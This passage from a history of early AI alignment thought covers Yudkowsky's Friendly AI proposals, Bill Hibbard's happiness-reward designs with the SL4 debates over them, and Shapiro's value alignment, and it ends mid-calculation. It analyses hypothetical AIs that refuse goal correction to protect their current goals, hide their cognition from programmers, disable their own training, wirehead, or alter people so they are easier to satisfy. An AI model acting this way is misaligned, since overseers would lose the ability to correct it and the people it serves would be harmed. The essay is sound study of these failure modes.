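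If the programmer says that it does, only the first column remains possible, and the machine's confidence rises from 10% to 9,000 out of 9,009, or 99.9%. It rises this far because the programmer's claim is false in only 9 of those cases. If the machine thought that programmers made this false claim one time in ten, the 9 would become 9,000, and the same statement would raise its confidence only to 50%.

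So the programmers have to be honest. If they exaggerate to make the machine take them seriously, and one in five of their "99% certain" statements proves wrong, it will learn to treat "99%" as "80%". They also have to be candid about bad odds. They can tell the machine that curiosity helps only about once in a thousand tries. If it starts out 98% confident in that claim, it could fail 1,694 times in a row and still be 90% confident that curiosity was worthwhile.

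Yudkowsky acknowledged a circularity here, because the machine's trust in its programmers also comes from its programmers. He replied that the machine can test their reliability against the facts. This works for claims about curiosity but much less well for claims about what is good, because the machine has no independent result to compare those with. He also conceded that a machine that started out believing affirmations were worthless might be impossible to reassure.

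### Injunctions and unity of will

An *injunction* is a rule that the machine follows even when its own calculation favours breaking it. Travellers who always leave for the airport half an hour early usually waste the half hour, but over the years they do better than those who calculate the margin for each trip. Injunctions protect against the mistakes of a machine too inexperienced to foresee what is wrong with a plan.

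Yudkowsky proposed that some injunctions allow no exceptions, for cases in which the machine would be more likely to break the rule by mistake than with good reason. His main example was "Never try to conceal your actions or cognitive state from your human programmers." A young AI may one day conclude that it ought to hide something. It should know in advance that this conclusion is a sign of a fault, because an AI whose goals have gone wrong would reach it more often than a sound one would.

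A much more intelligent AI might be right to conceal something, so the rule against concealment has to lapse at some point, and the AI would have to judge when. Yudkowsky thought it could safely be told to drop the rule once it was well past human intelligence, with a margin for error, because it would lack the human tendency toward self-flattery. This argument looks weak because, although human overconfidence may well be a product of evolution, a program could overrate itself for other reasons, such as a bug.

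He also saw that an AI which no longer wants to be Friendly probably won't care about its injunctions. They are mainly useful earlier, while the AI's goals are still sound and it can help its programmers build safeguards against a later version of itself with unsound goals. For example, it could write a readable summary of its thoughts to storage that it can't alter, so that a plan to deceive would be on record before the deception began.

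Yudkowsky thought that a machine might help build restraints against itself, because of what he called *unity of will*. When John Doe says that his philosophy is to look out for John Doe, Sally Smith hears advice to look out for Sally Smith. People make this substitution automatically, and it sets their interests against each other. A machine that thought about itself in the third person would not make the substitution. If someone asked it to assess a new and untested AI, it would recommend safeguards, and it would do the same if it were that AI.

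Yudkowsky wanted to avoid an arms race between programmers and the AI they built. If the machine doesn't accept a constraint, the programmers need a second constraint to protect the first, then a third to protect the second, and every gain in the machine's intelligence threatens all of them. If it does accept the constraint, each gain in intelligence helps it maintain that constraint, and it would even restore the constraint if somebody deleted it.

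All this assumes that the machine isn't selfish. Yudkowsky argued that selfishness is a product of natural selection and would not appear in a machine unless someone put it there. But he also noticed that an unselfish machine could behave in some of the same ways, because certain subgoals are "convergent", meaning that they help with almost any supergoal. His list included self-improvement, the conversion of all available matter (human bodies included) into computers, and the preservation of the machine's present supergoal. The last is the most awkward for his plan, because a machine can agree with its programmers about every safeguard against error and still refuse to let them change its goal, if the change would be an error by the standard of its present goal.

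### A goal that can be wrong

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI takes this to mean it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The horrified programmer asks it to revise its goal, but the AI replies that revision would greatly reduce the number of copies, and it goes ahead with the copying.

Yudkowsky used the term *external reference semantics* for a design in which the machine's supergoal can be wrong. The machine treats the supergoal content in its memory as its current best guess at what Friendliness is, and it treats the programmers' statements as evidence. The goal refers to something outside the machine, much as a belief about the weather refers to the weather.

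A small calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let goal A be "make copies of the programmer" and goal B be "look after the programmer". Pursuing the right goal is worth 100 points and pursuing the wrong one is worth nothing. The programmer now says, "I meant B." Every machine in the table assigns a 90% chance to him saying this if B is right. The machines differ in how confident they were of A beforehand and in how likely they think he would be to say this if A were right.

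| Confidence in A before | Chance he says "B" if A is right | Confidence in B after | Expected score, keeping A | Expected score, switching to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 90% | 1% | 91% | 9 | 91 |
| 90% | 20% | 33% | 67 | 33 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 8% | 92 | 8 |

The machine that is certain of A started with a probability of zero for B, which no evidence can raise. It therefore concludes that the programmer has misspoken, and expects to lose everything by listening to him. Making it more intelligent would not help, because the conclusion follows from its starting probability.

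The machine in the second row starts out 90% confident in A. The chance that B is right and he says so is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The chance that A is right and he says "B" anyway is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The first is ten times the second, so the machine becomes 91% confident in B and switches. It accepts the correction because doing so serves its own goal.

Uncertainty alone is not enough. The machine in the third row has the same doubts about A but trusts the programmer less, and it keeps making copies. A started out nine times as likely as B. For the programmer's saying "B" to make B the more likely goal, the machine has to believe that he is more than nine times as likely to say it when B is right as when A is right. It must therefore believe that he knows something about the right goal that it doesn't, and that he generally says what he thinks.

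A machine with these beliefs also has a reason to ask before it acts. If the second machine starts on A at once, it can expect 90 points. If it first waits to hear whether the programmer objects, it can expect 98.1, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay loses fewer than 8.1 points. The certain machine gains nothing by waiting. Chajewska and her colleagues had used the same reasoning to decide when to ask a patient another question.

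The programmer's words are evidence about the goal, not the goal itself. Yudkowsky's second version of the story shows why this matters. Someone has patched the AI so that its real supergoal is the programmer's satisfaction with its goals. It now abandons the copies without complaint and offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. (Yudkowsky later raised a related objection to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's plan to reward machines for human happiness.) A machine that treats the programmer's approval as evidence has no reason to manufacture it, because manufactured approval isn't evidence about the goal.

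The last row of the table shows a problem that external reference does not solve. The more a machine learns, the more confident it becomes, and the harder it is to correct. At 99.9% confidence in A, it ignores a programmer whom it would have obeyed at 90%. It is right to do so if its confidence is well founded, but if it has learned from bad evidence or reasoned badly, its programmers can no longer correct it. They also cannot correct it if the right goal is some third possibility, C, that nobody gave it the means to consider. C then has a probability of zero, and the machine ignores the programmer just as the one in the first row does.

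### Learning the programmers' reasons

So far the machine has to trust its programmers' statements, but these may be mistaken too. *Shaper/anchor semantics* was meant to let the machine correct errors in what they had taught it. A *shaper* is one of the causes of people's moral opinions. A summary of the book on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, gives as examples the belief that people are morally equal, a more intuitive sense of moral symmetry, and, close to the bottom layer of thought, ideas about cause and effect. A machine that has these principles can predict how its programmers would answer a question they have never considered, and can sometimes tell that an answer they did give was wrong. *Anchors* let it pick up principles that the programmers follow without knowing it.

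An imaginary planet from earlier in the book illustrates the point. Its great political issue is which side of the road to drive on. Dexters favour the right and Sinisters the left. Both want fewer accidents, and each group believes its own rule prevents more of them. If Dexters build an AI and store "drive on the right" as its goal, it will keep to the right regardless of the accident figures. If they also give it their reason, it can check the figures and may overrule the Dexters.

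Yudkowsky thought that the programmers' motives would matter too. If programmers told the machine which ways of making decisions were good, and one programmer added a rule he was secretly ashamed of, the rule would conflict with those standards and the machine would have grounds to reject it.

This requires the machine to infer much more than the rewards that Ng and Russell had already found ambiguous. It must use a limited number of statements from a few programmers to work out the whole process by which people form moral opinions. Very likely, many processes will fit those statements but disagree about cases nobody has discussed. Most moral disputes are also unlike the one between the Dexters and the Sinisters, in which everyone wants the same thing and the facts can settle the disagreement.

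### A design that can be wrong

Shapers and anchors can't correct a mistake in the idea of shapers and anchors itself, or in the way the programmers built the goal system. *Causal validity semantics*, the most ambitious part of the book, deals with such mistakes. The machine treats its entire design as the effect of certain causes, chiefly its programmers' intentions, and checks whether those causes worked properly.

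On this view, the machine's own code has no special authority. A line of code is evidence that a programmer thought it was a good idea. Writing a craving for ice cream into the code will work no better than typing a statement that the machine ought to have one. A machine that found the statement unconvincing would, once mature, find the code unconvincing too and remove it.

In the third version of the story about mommy and daddy, the AI has causal validity semantics. It reasons that its goals are supposed to come from what a sane programmer wants, and that his new statement is a better guide because he has probably learned something since his first instruction. It agrees to the revision, but tells him it has already transformed the American Midwest. In the fourth version, the AI has more practice with external reference, some injunctions, and several rounds of "wisdom tournaments" (exercises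 in which an AI imagines how it would have handled a problem with part of its knowledge missing or faulty). It remembers that it has misread its goals before and that a ten-second delay would do little harm, so it asks before acting.

The best account of how such a machine would reason is an imaginary lesson for an AI called Aileen, which Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Re*, a reply to a reader on the SL4 mailing list. Aileen's programmer tells her that horrified programmers are a sign, though not an infallible one, that somebody built the AI wrongly. Selfish programmers might be horrified to find that their AI had become altruistic and would not make them kings of the world. The test is whether the programmers would still think they were right if they were more intelligent.

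Aileen objects that the AIs in the stories made mistakes that followed from the foundations of their reasoning. In their place, she would conclude from her own foundations that she was right, and a surface rule about horrified programmers would not outweigh them. The programmer first suggests that she assign every statement a small chance of being false. She answers that this helps very little, because doubting everything gives her no reason to favour the programmers.

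His second suggestion is that she compare the consequences. If she gives way and the programmers are wrong, she will probably still be able to see the mistake and correct it later, but if she refuses and they are right, nobody may be able to undo the result. She can accept this argument. She also concludes, and the programmer agrees, that if the programmers start to contradict what they once taught her about recognising mistakes just to make her agree, they are more likely to be the ones in the wrong.

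The argument from recoverable errors is the strongest in the exchange, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the proposal. It gives even a fairly confident machine a reason to defer, which partly addresses the problem in the last row of the table. But the machine must still judge correctly which errors it could recover from. Aileen's conclusion is sensible, but it also gives her a reason to disobey programmers who have honestly changed their minds.

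### How much of this was a design

The quantitative parts of the book use the standard tools of expected utility and Bayes' theorem, and someone could have programmed the thunderstorm example in 2001. Yudkowsky also defined his terms with some care. For the rule against concealment, he listed what a machine would have to represent to understand the rule, including its model of how the programmers model it.

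The book describes the distinctive parts of his proposal only in words. It has no algorithm for extracting shapers from what people say, and no procedure by which a machine could trace a line of its code back to an intention and decide whether the intention was sound. He admitted that he had chosen the probabilities in the curiosity example arbitrarily. He believed that a machine that reconsidered its repeated attempts in advance would make the same choices as one that took them one at a time, but wrote that he "can't be bothered to prove this result", and offered to name anyone who did. The lack of formal detail was partly a matter of principle, because he held that any form of thought simple enough to formalise mathematically was too simple to contribute much to intelligence. The year before, Ng and Russell had published a theorem that solved a far smaller problem but that other people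 could check.

Yudkowsky also claimed that if the programmers got the core right, the result would be "not *a* Friendly AI, but *the* Friendly AI", the same whichever team had built it. That requires human moral thinking to have enough in common for the corrections to converge. Anand, the SL4 reader whose questions prompted the 2002 reply, asked what evidence cognitive science offered for this. Yudkowsky answered that he claimed only that *some* set of shared characteristics existed, and cited the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argue that complex adaptations almost always belong to a whole species. Even if they are right, people could share the same mental adaptations and still reach different moral conclusions, as people brought up in different places do.

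None of this shook Yudkowsky's confidence at the time. He told Anand that he felt "tentatively ready" to call the design structurally inescapable. The AI would see him as a fallible programmer, he argued, so it should be able to recognise as wrong anything he could imagine going wrong with the design. The argument was weak because it covered only failures he could imagine, and he had started from the assumption that programmers make fundamental errors they haven't thought of.

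Yudkowsky replaced the goal first. He presented *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as an update to the part of the theory that describes Friendliness itself, and so gave up volition-based Friendliness as the working answer. The test he had given Aileen, of what people would think if they were more intelligent, moved from the correction mechanism to the centre of the goal. The update did not supply the missing algorithms. Daniel Dewey formalized uncertainty about goals in 2011, but his equations cover only a machine that is unsure which goal is right, not one that treats its own design as possibly flawed.

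## Bill Hibbard's plan to reward machines for human happiness, 2001 to 2012

In the same year as *Creating Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the simpler proposal of rewarding the machine when people are happy. He explained it in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a three-page column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*. He expected intelligent machines within about a century and thought that the most advanced would talk with billions of people at once.

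The proposal has three steps:

1. Train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Build the result permanently into more intelligent learning machines as their "innate" emotions. Human happiness then reinforces whatever behaviour led to it, and unhappiness discourages it.
3. Have these machines learn to predict people's future happiness, much as investors' programs learn to predict prices, and use the predictions as rewards too.

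In reinforcement learning terms, the trained recogniser is the reward function. Russell had wanted programs to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, whereas Hibbard chose happiness as the goal in advance and used learning only to detect it.

Hibbard called the resulting motive love. A machine that maximised average happiness might raise the average by letting unhappy people die, so he wanted it to care about each person separately, as a mother does about her children. A machine that valued people's company might force itself on them, so he wanted it to value their wanting its company instead. He also wanted it to count everyone's happiness and have no values in its own interest. People who moved their minds into machines would have to accept the same built-in love for everybody else.

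### Emotions instead of laws

Hibbard presented his plan as an alternative to Asimov's laws. He argued that laws are ambiguous, and he disliked the thought of a superintelligent machine looking for loopholes, like a lawyer, in the laws that governed it. *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* argues that somebody has to judge how a law applies to a particular case. If the machine judges its own conduct, the law protects no one, and if people judge it, they will be overwhelmed by the complexity of problems that only the machine understands. Hibbard compared such laws to expert systems, programs made of hand-written rules, which had failed to produce general intelligence because the world doesn't fit a fixed set of rules.

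The argument works well against fixed laws, but "happiness" also has to be interpreted. People's interests conflict, so a machine designed to make everyone happy must choose whom to disappoint. Hibbard expected it to learn how to choose from its human teachers, who should therefore be sane and well-meaning. His safeguard depends on what the machine learns from their example, which is no easier to check than how it interprets a law.

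Hibbard was more worried about who would build the machines. Companies would want them to maximise profit, and armies would want them to win wars. Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, had called for a ban on intelligent machines in 2000, but Hibbard thought voters would never give up the prospect of wealth without work. He wanted governments to regulate the machines' motives instead, as they regulated cars and household chemicals. Vinge had expected competition to favour dangerous machines, but Hibbard thought machines that loved everyone would still have plenty of customers.

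Hibbard thought the campaign for safe AI had to start before people were hurt, unlike most campaigns for safer products, because a superintelligent machine could dominate the debate about its own regulation. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he gave two reasons to hope that regulation could work. Regulated machines would be good at finding illegal ones, and a superintelligence would need long contact with people to learn about them, which would be hard to hide. He did not explain how an inspector would verify that a machine loved everybody, and his critics on SL4 doubted that his own design would produce such a machine.

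### The exchange of December 2002

The column summarized a book that Hibbard had drafted. By late 2002 the book was out, and he was defending its ideas on the list. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would disable its own training as soon as it could rewrite its code.

Hibbard replied on 12 December that Yudkowsky must have a crude learner in mind. A good learner has to solve the *temporal credit assignment problem* by working out which of many earlier actions caused a later reward. For example, a chess player who loses on move 40 may have to discover that the mistake came on move 12. Hibbard believed minds do this with a *simulation model*, an internal model of the world in which they can replay events and try out alternatives. He thought planning and reasoning about goals grow out of such a model.

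That evening, Yudkowsky answered that he had already assumed a simulation model and that it made no difference. As he had noted in *Creating Friendly AI*, a machine has a reason to protect its present goals, so this one would remove the components through which training could alter them. Its goals would then stay as they were at that point in its training.

Yudkowsky was right that a model doesn't remove the incentive. If anything, a better model lets the machine predict more accurately how its training would change its goals. But he assumed a machine that values what its past rewards taught it to value. A machine that values future reward itself would keep the reward system and try to control it, which is wireheading. Hibbard had not said which kind of machine he meant.

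Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted. He thought at the time that "good" meant people getting what they wanted, but he expected that he might be wrong, and he asked how Hibbard's design would recover if its programmers made a philosophical error. The 2001 design could not recover, because the programmers fixed the choice of happiness, and then the recogniser, before the intelligent machine started learning.

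### Dolls, drugs and a baby's love

The best-known objection to Hibbard's plan appeared on SL4 in May 2003. Yudkowsky argued that a machine rewarded for happy faces, voices and body language could satisfy its goal by giving people a euphoria drug or by manufacturing quintillions of tiny mannequins. He argued that the machine would seem to work properly until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins.

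Hibbard replied the next day, arguing that simple values become complex through learning. A baby loves its mother because of touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As it learns more about her and the world, its simulation model connects these simple rewards to a rich set of concerns for her. Hibbard said the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple reward for him too, but nothing in his model of the world suggested drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He argued that an intelligent machine would likewise learn that happiness goes with family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and that misery goes with loneliness, hunger and addiction. He added that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any values tied to something a machine can observe, and that values tied to nothing observable leave a designer free to interpret them as he likes.

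This is a serious reply, and its last point is a fair criticism of *Creating Friendly AI*. The analogy with the baby is weaker. Hibbard wrote elsewhere that evolution gave human brains strong prior assumptions about the world, which make learning efficient. Those assumptions may also be why a child comes to care about the mother rather than the warmth and the milk. A machine without them could learn just as much about people and still want only the sounds and smiles.

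The two also disagreed about who should decide. Yudkowsky wrote that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said people would have to choose whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute.

### The revision of 2004

Hibbard changed the design in a paper for an AAAI symposium, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004). He now thought a fixed recogniser unsafe, because the world would keep changing, especially once it contained intelligent machines. He replaced it with two sets of learning processes that run at the same time:

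- One set learns to recognise people and their happiness. Agreement from the people it currently recognises is its reward.
- The other learns how to act in the world. Its reward is human happiness, as the first set currently recognises it.

Hibbard also specified the reward in more detail. The machine should weight the distant future heavily, so that it would not cause later misery for the sake of immediate pleasure. It should give more weight to relieving unhappiness than to increasing happiness. After people died, it might keep counting them at the lowest possible value, so that it could never increase its reward by letting an unhappy person die. He thought that these details were political and that the public should settle them.

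In the 2005 essay, Hibbard changed the target to "long-term life satisfaction", an idea he took from psychologists who distinguish a good life from a pleasant feeling. He relied on what people express because he thought this respected their freedom better than a formula for well-being would.

Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 member, objected in June 2006 that a machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that nobody would recognise a person in that state as satisfied with life. He said that we see satisfaction in people who are active, loved, curious and busy with meaningful work, and that the machine would recognise it as we do. Powell said that he cared about what people say they want, while Hibbard's machine would only try to make them happy. Hibbard answered that people express their emotions largely through what they say and the whole way they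 live.

The revision partly answers Yudkowsky's 2002 complaint, since people can now correct the machine's idea of happiness after it starts work. But it is circular, because the people who approve the machine's judgements are those it already recognises as people. If it begins to count a convincing doll as a person, it will also treat the doll's agreement as evidence. Yudkowsky's argument about frozen goals also applies, because a machine designed to pursue happiness as it currently recognises it has a reason to stop the relearning.

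### Would the recogniser learn the right category?

In a draft chapter on the global risks of AI, Yudkowsky quoted the 2001 column as an example of failure. Hibbard protested on 5 June 2006. In their messages over the next ten days, they mixed the question of whether a recogniser that learned from examples would draw its boundaries where its makers wanted them with the question of whether a more intelligent machine would correct a wrong boundary or take advantage of it.

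Yudkowsky illustrated the question about boundaries with a story about the US Army that he admitted he had never traced to a source. Researchers train a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classifies another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it does no better than chance. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather.

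In the chapter, he asked whether Hibbard's machine would end up covering the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network. He also argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its recogniser would be better than any human at reading faces and would not be fooled by tiny pictures. Finally, he said that he had replaced the 2001 design, so a fair critic should discuss the later one.

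Yudkowsky replied that the problem was general. He said he had used the 2001 passage because it was clear and came from a peer-reviewed journal, and he offered a footnote linking to Hibbard's response. He said he would have to accept it if someone quoted *Creating Friendly AI* as an example of what not to do. A few days later he said he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in that book that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard result about the value of information.

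In his message of 12 June, Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them as someone intended. Any program can tell a photograph of a face from a drawing of one, because the pixels differ, but the pixels don't determine whether both belong in the category "smile".

He developed the point in a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*, by counting the possible categories. In a smaller case than his, with black-and-white images of 2 × 2 pixels, there are 16 possible images and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. Once a teacher has labelled ten images, 64 divisions still agree with every label. Each of the other six images is a smile in 32 of these divisions and a non-smile in the other 32. The labels alone give no information about these six images, so the learner's answers depend on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some rules to others.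 There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images of 256 × 256 pixels, and no training set could include more than a tiny fraction of them.

Hibbard gave his best answer to this on 15 June 2006. He argued that people agree about most classifications, because otherwise they could not understand each other, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. Some cases would be borderline, but a tiny smiling face would not, because hardly anybody would call it a human being. He also pointed out that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, which many algorithms might solve, so the failure of one simple network proved little about reinforcement learning in general.

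Human agreement is good evidence that some learners find the categories people intend, but not that every capable learner will, since people have similar brains and similar lives. Yudkowsky's counting argument shows that examples alone are not enough to identify the intended category. Any successful learner, human or artificial, also relies on a bias, and the argument does not establish whether a machine's bias would suit the category "happy person".

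*Magical Categories* has a better example than the smiling faces, the case of Terri Schiavo. She was an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal and political fight. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because the considerations that matter in her case did not affect how anyone labelled those pictures. Hibbard's consensus is missing in such cases. New technology keeps producing them, and a powerful machine would create many more.

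### Would a more intelligent machine correct the mistake?

In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page where he collected the exchange, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself. He argued that Yudkowsky's scenario requires a machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny drawing from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that the machine need not be confused to make tiny smiling faces. It has no chance to review the code for its reward and send it back if the programmers made a mistake. While it is weak, it cannot make the faces in bulk, so nobody has occasion to teach it that they don't count. Once it can, the reward from making them outweighs any effect of people's frowns.

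Intelligence alone doesn't help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the fixed recogniser distinguishes happy people from tiny models of smiling faces very well, giving 0.9 points for each person and only 0.01 for each model. Ten billion happy people would be worth 9 billion points, but a trillion models would be worth 10 billion. The machine would build the models even if it knew that the programmers would be horrified, because that knowledge has no effect on its score.

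On 7 June, Hibbard had listed six conditions for a fair test of his ideas, and one of them would prevent this. The machine was to average people's happiness, or combine it in some other way that didn't favour larger numbers. A trillion models at 0.01 points each would lower the average, so the machine would gain only from something that scored higher than a real happy person. A flawed recogniser might well give such a score to something that isn't a person, and a very capable machine would be good at finding it. Yudkowsky dismissed the six conditions as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic", which was unfair to the one about averaging.

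A comment on *Magical Categories* separates the two questions more clearly than either man had. A later commenter credits it to Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind. Its writer argues that a superintelligent machine must be able to form deep and reliable abstractions, so it would not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident. It could still fill the world with smiling faces if that was its goal.

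So Hibbard was right that the machine would understand the difference, but he also needed it to act on that difference. In his 2004 design, he tried to achieve this by rewarding the recogniser for agreeing with people, so that the machine would use its intelligence to get the category right. Yudkowsky objected that "agreement" is one more category the machine must learn from examples. The machine might satisfy it with tiny speakers that chirp approval.

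Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky considered a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile. It would behave well as long as pleasing its programmers was the only way to get smiles. Later it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies. It would do this without being mistaken about what a smile is. Another commenter thought the example implausible, and suggested a machine that drugs the water supply and leaves everyone profoundly content.

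### The error Hibbard conceded

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, a one-page note from September 2012, Hibbard (2012) admitted that the plan would fail because the machine would increase its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. The admission covered his publications of 2001, 2004 and 2008, including the version that used long-term life satisfaction. He described the error as a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that the AI theorist Marcus Hutter had pointed out in 2005 and Daniel Dewey in 2011.

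He still called the argument about smiling faces an error, and said only that his admission had made it "moot".

The distinction is reasonable. A machine that mistakes dolls for people has learned the wrong category, whereas the machine in Hibbard's note correctly recognises satisfied people but changes what satisfies them. It might, for example, make everyone find deep meaning in counting pebbles. These people would be active and sincere, so they would pass the test Hibbard had used to answer Powell. But his critics had come close to describing this failure in 2003, with the euphoria drug, and in 2006, with the pleasure centres, and Hibbard credits neither of them in the note.

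### Utility over a model of the world

By then, Hibbard was working on a different kind of design. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued in 2011 that many agents would use a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace what it observes with whatever it likes. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed to avoid this in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its history of actions and observations. It then computes its utility from the state of the world according to the model:

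u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here h is the history so far, q is the most probable model given h, and z is one possible sequence of states of the world. The agent weights the utility of each sequence by its probability.

Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He judged their happiness from his model of the world.

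Suppose a machine has to keep a dog's bowl full. The bowl is full 90% of the time if the machine watches and refills it, and 20% of the time if the machine neglects it. The machine could also install a delusion box, which would make its camera always show a full bowl. An agent rewarded for what the camera shows scores refilling the bowl at 0.9 and using the box at 1, so it uses the box. An agent with a model-based utility function would remember installing the box and would no longer treat the picture as evidence about the bowl. It scores refilling the bowl at 0.9 and using the box, which leaves the bowl neglected, at 0.2, so it refills the bowl.

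This is the distinction between crates and the crate counter that makes wireheading pointless, expressed as a formula for an agent that has to learn about its world. Hibbard supported it with two simple examples and acknowledged that he had no proof for a broad class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a counterexample to the general claim. If the utility function depends on a part of the world's state that includes the reward reading, the agent still prefers the delusion.

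The old question about categories also applies here, because the designers do not know in advance what the learned model will look like. They have to describe the things they care about, such as a particular person, with text or pictures and have the agent find the matching structure in its model. Hibbard recognised that the search might find nothing. It might also find the wrong thing, as the Army's network did. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he acknowledged that a utility function computed from a learned model can only approximate what the designers intended.

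### Letting people judge as they are now

A model-based utility function does not stop a machine from changing people, because the satisfied people in its model would then be real. Hibbard addressed this problem in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), which he said superseded his earlier proposals. He reasoned that learning human values takes a powerful AI, but that a powerful AI is safe only if it already knows them. He therefore divided the work between two agents.

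The first agent only learns. It observes people, including their conversations with many separate "surrogate" AIs of about human ability, and reports a model of the world that contains a model of each person's values. Hibbard proved that it has no reason to do anything else. The history it learns from is complete before it computes its report, and it doesn't predict the report's effects. The proof does not cover the surrogates, which he assumed to be safe.

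The second agent acts. To evaluate a possible future, it takes the model of each person as of the day the agent was switched on, and has this simulated person explore the future and score it from 0 to 1. It then adjusts the scores so that an improvement counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off, and averages them.

The agent's choice depends on whether it counts people's present or future opinions. Suppose a woman would rate her life with better medicine at 0.8, whether the agent asks her present or her future self. If the agent instead altered her brain so that anything satisfied her, her future self would rate the resulting life at 1, but her present self would rate it at 0.1. An agent that counts future opinions would alter her brain, while one that counts present opinions would choose the medicine. The designers also fix the list of people whose opinions count at the start,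 so that the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

This prevents the error of 2001 as long as the simulated people judge as the real ones would. It also ties the machine to what people value on a particular day. Hibbard wanted the machine to relearn its model of the world regularly and asked whether it should update the list of people as well. If it also relearns people's values, its goal can change when they change their minds, but any influence it has had on them becomes part of that goal too.

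The paper won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best safety paper at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) wrote that the paper had since been largely forgotten. He found very similar ideas in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, published that year, and took the agreement as a form of vindication.

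## User-agent value alignment, 2001 to 2004

Hibbard's recogniser had to turn "a happy person" into something a machine could detect, and his critics doubted that it would identify the right thing. Daniel Shapiro, a researcher trained in AI and management science, was studying the same mismatch in a more ordinary setting, such as a self-driving car. The passenger judges a trip by whether it was safe, quick and comfortable, but the car's sensors measure only distances and speeds.

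Shapiro had been interested in this gap for some years. Schoppers and Shapiro (1998), in *Designing embedded agents to optimize end-user objectives*, proposed scoring a control program by what its users care about, such as safety or throughput, even if the program could not perceive it. Their method calculates how the users' score would change if the program made each change of state slightly more or less likely. A designer uses the result to improve the program, then repeats the process. Only the designer uses the objective, which the program never represents. In his 2001 Stanford doctoral thesis, Shapiro asked instead how to give the agent a reward function that would lead it to serve its user.

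He called this "value alignment". In *User-agent value alignment* (2002), Shapiro and Ross Shachter, a Stanford decision analyst, treated it as a *principal-agent problem*, the economists' term for the problem of delegating work to someone you can't fully trust. For example, a shop owner, the principal, hires a salesman, the agent, who would rather take things easy. She can't watch him all day, so she pays him a commission. A program would not need a commission, because its designer can write its reward function directly. But while the owner and the salesman agree about what a sale is, Shapiro and Shachter were concerned with a principal and an agent that lack "a common problem frame", because the agent is a machine with a limited set of perceptions and actions. They claimed to have found conditions necessary for trust between the two, and to have proved that designers can always create them.

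### A symposium on safe learning

They presented the paper at a symposium on safe learning agents, one of nine symposia that AAAI held in Palo Alto on 25–27 March 2002. A program that behaves well when its users install it may behave differently after it has learned from experience, and the contributors wanted ways to predict or limit the change. AAAI's contents page, *Safe Learning Agents*, lists ten papers on subjects from control theory to learning in primates, but none of the titles refers to superhuman machines.

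*Safe Adaptation in an Automotive Vehicle*, a Motorola paper by Miller, Massey and Gardner, described a planned assistant that would warn distracted drivers and adapt to each driver's habits and skill. The paper set a modest standard for safety, counting adaptation as safe if the assistant's advice made a driver no more likely to make a wrong choice than having no assistant. The researchers planned to run each adapted version alongside the older one until they had enough experience to trust it, and listed how much experience would be enough as an open question.

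Shapiro wanted something stronger, a guarantee that people could have before the agent started learning. His concern was partly commercial, since he thought people would be more willing to use autonomous agents if they had such a guarantee. By 2004, the argument for the method was that perceived risk was keeping autonomous systems out of use, and that better communication of the user's interests could remove much of that risk.

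### From what the reward covers to what the agent does

In 2003, Shapiro and his colleague Melinda Gervasio published a short account of the method. In *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, Shapiro and Gervasio defined two kinds of alignment:

- *Structural alignment* means that the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that the agent's reward function also covers. This is a *conditional independence*. If someone already knows the values of those features, learning which action the agent took tells them nothing more about the user's utility.
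- *Functional alignment* means that the agent always chooses the action the user prefers.

To get from the first to the second, the designers start by giving the agent *surrogate features*, which it can sense and which stand in for things the user cares about. Time to impact with the car in front, for example, can stand in for safety. Then, for each situation x that the agent can perceive, they set the reward equal to the user's expected utility in that situation:

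R(x) = Σ P(y | x) × U(y)

Here y is the situation as the user would describe it, and many different y can look the same to the agent.

A short calculation shows why this works. The agent ranks each action a by its expected reward, and the user ranks it by its expected utility:

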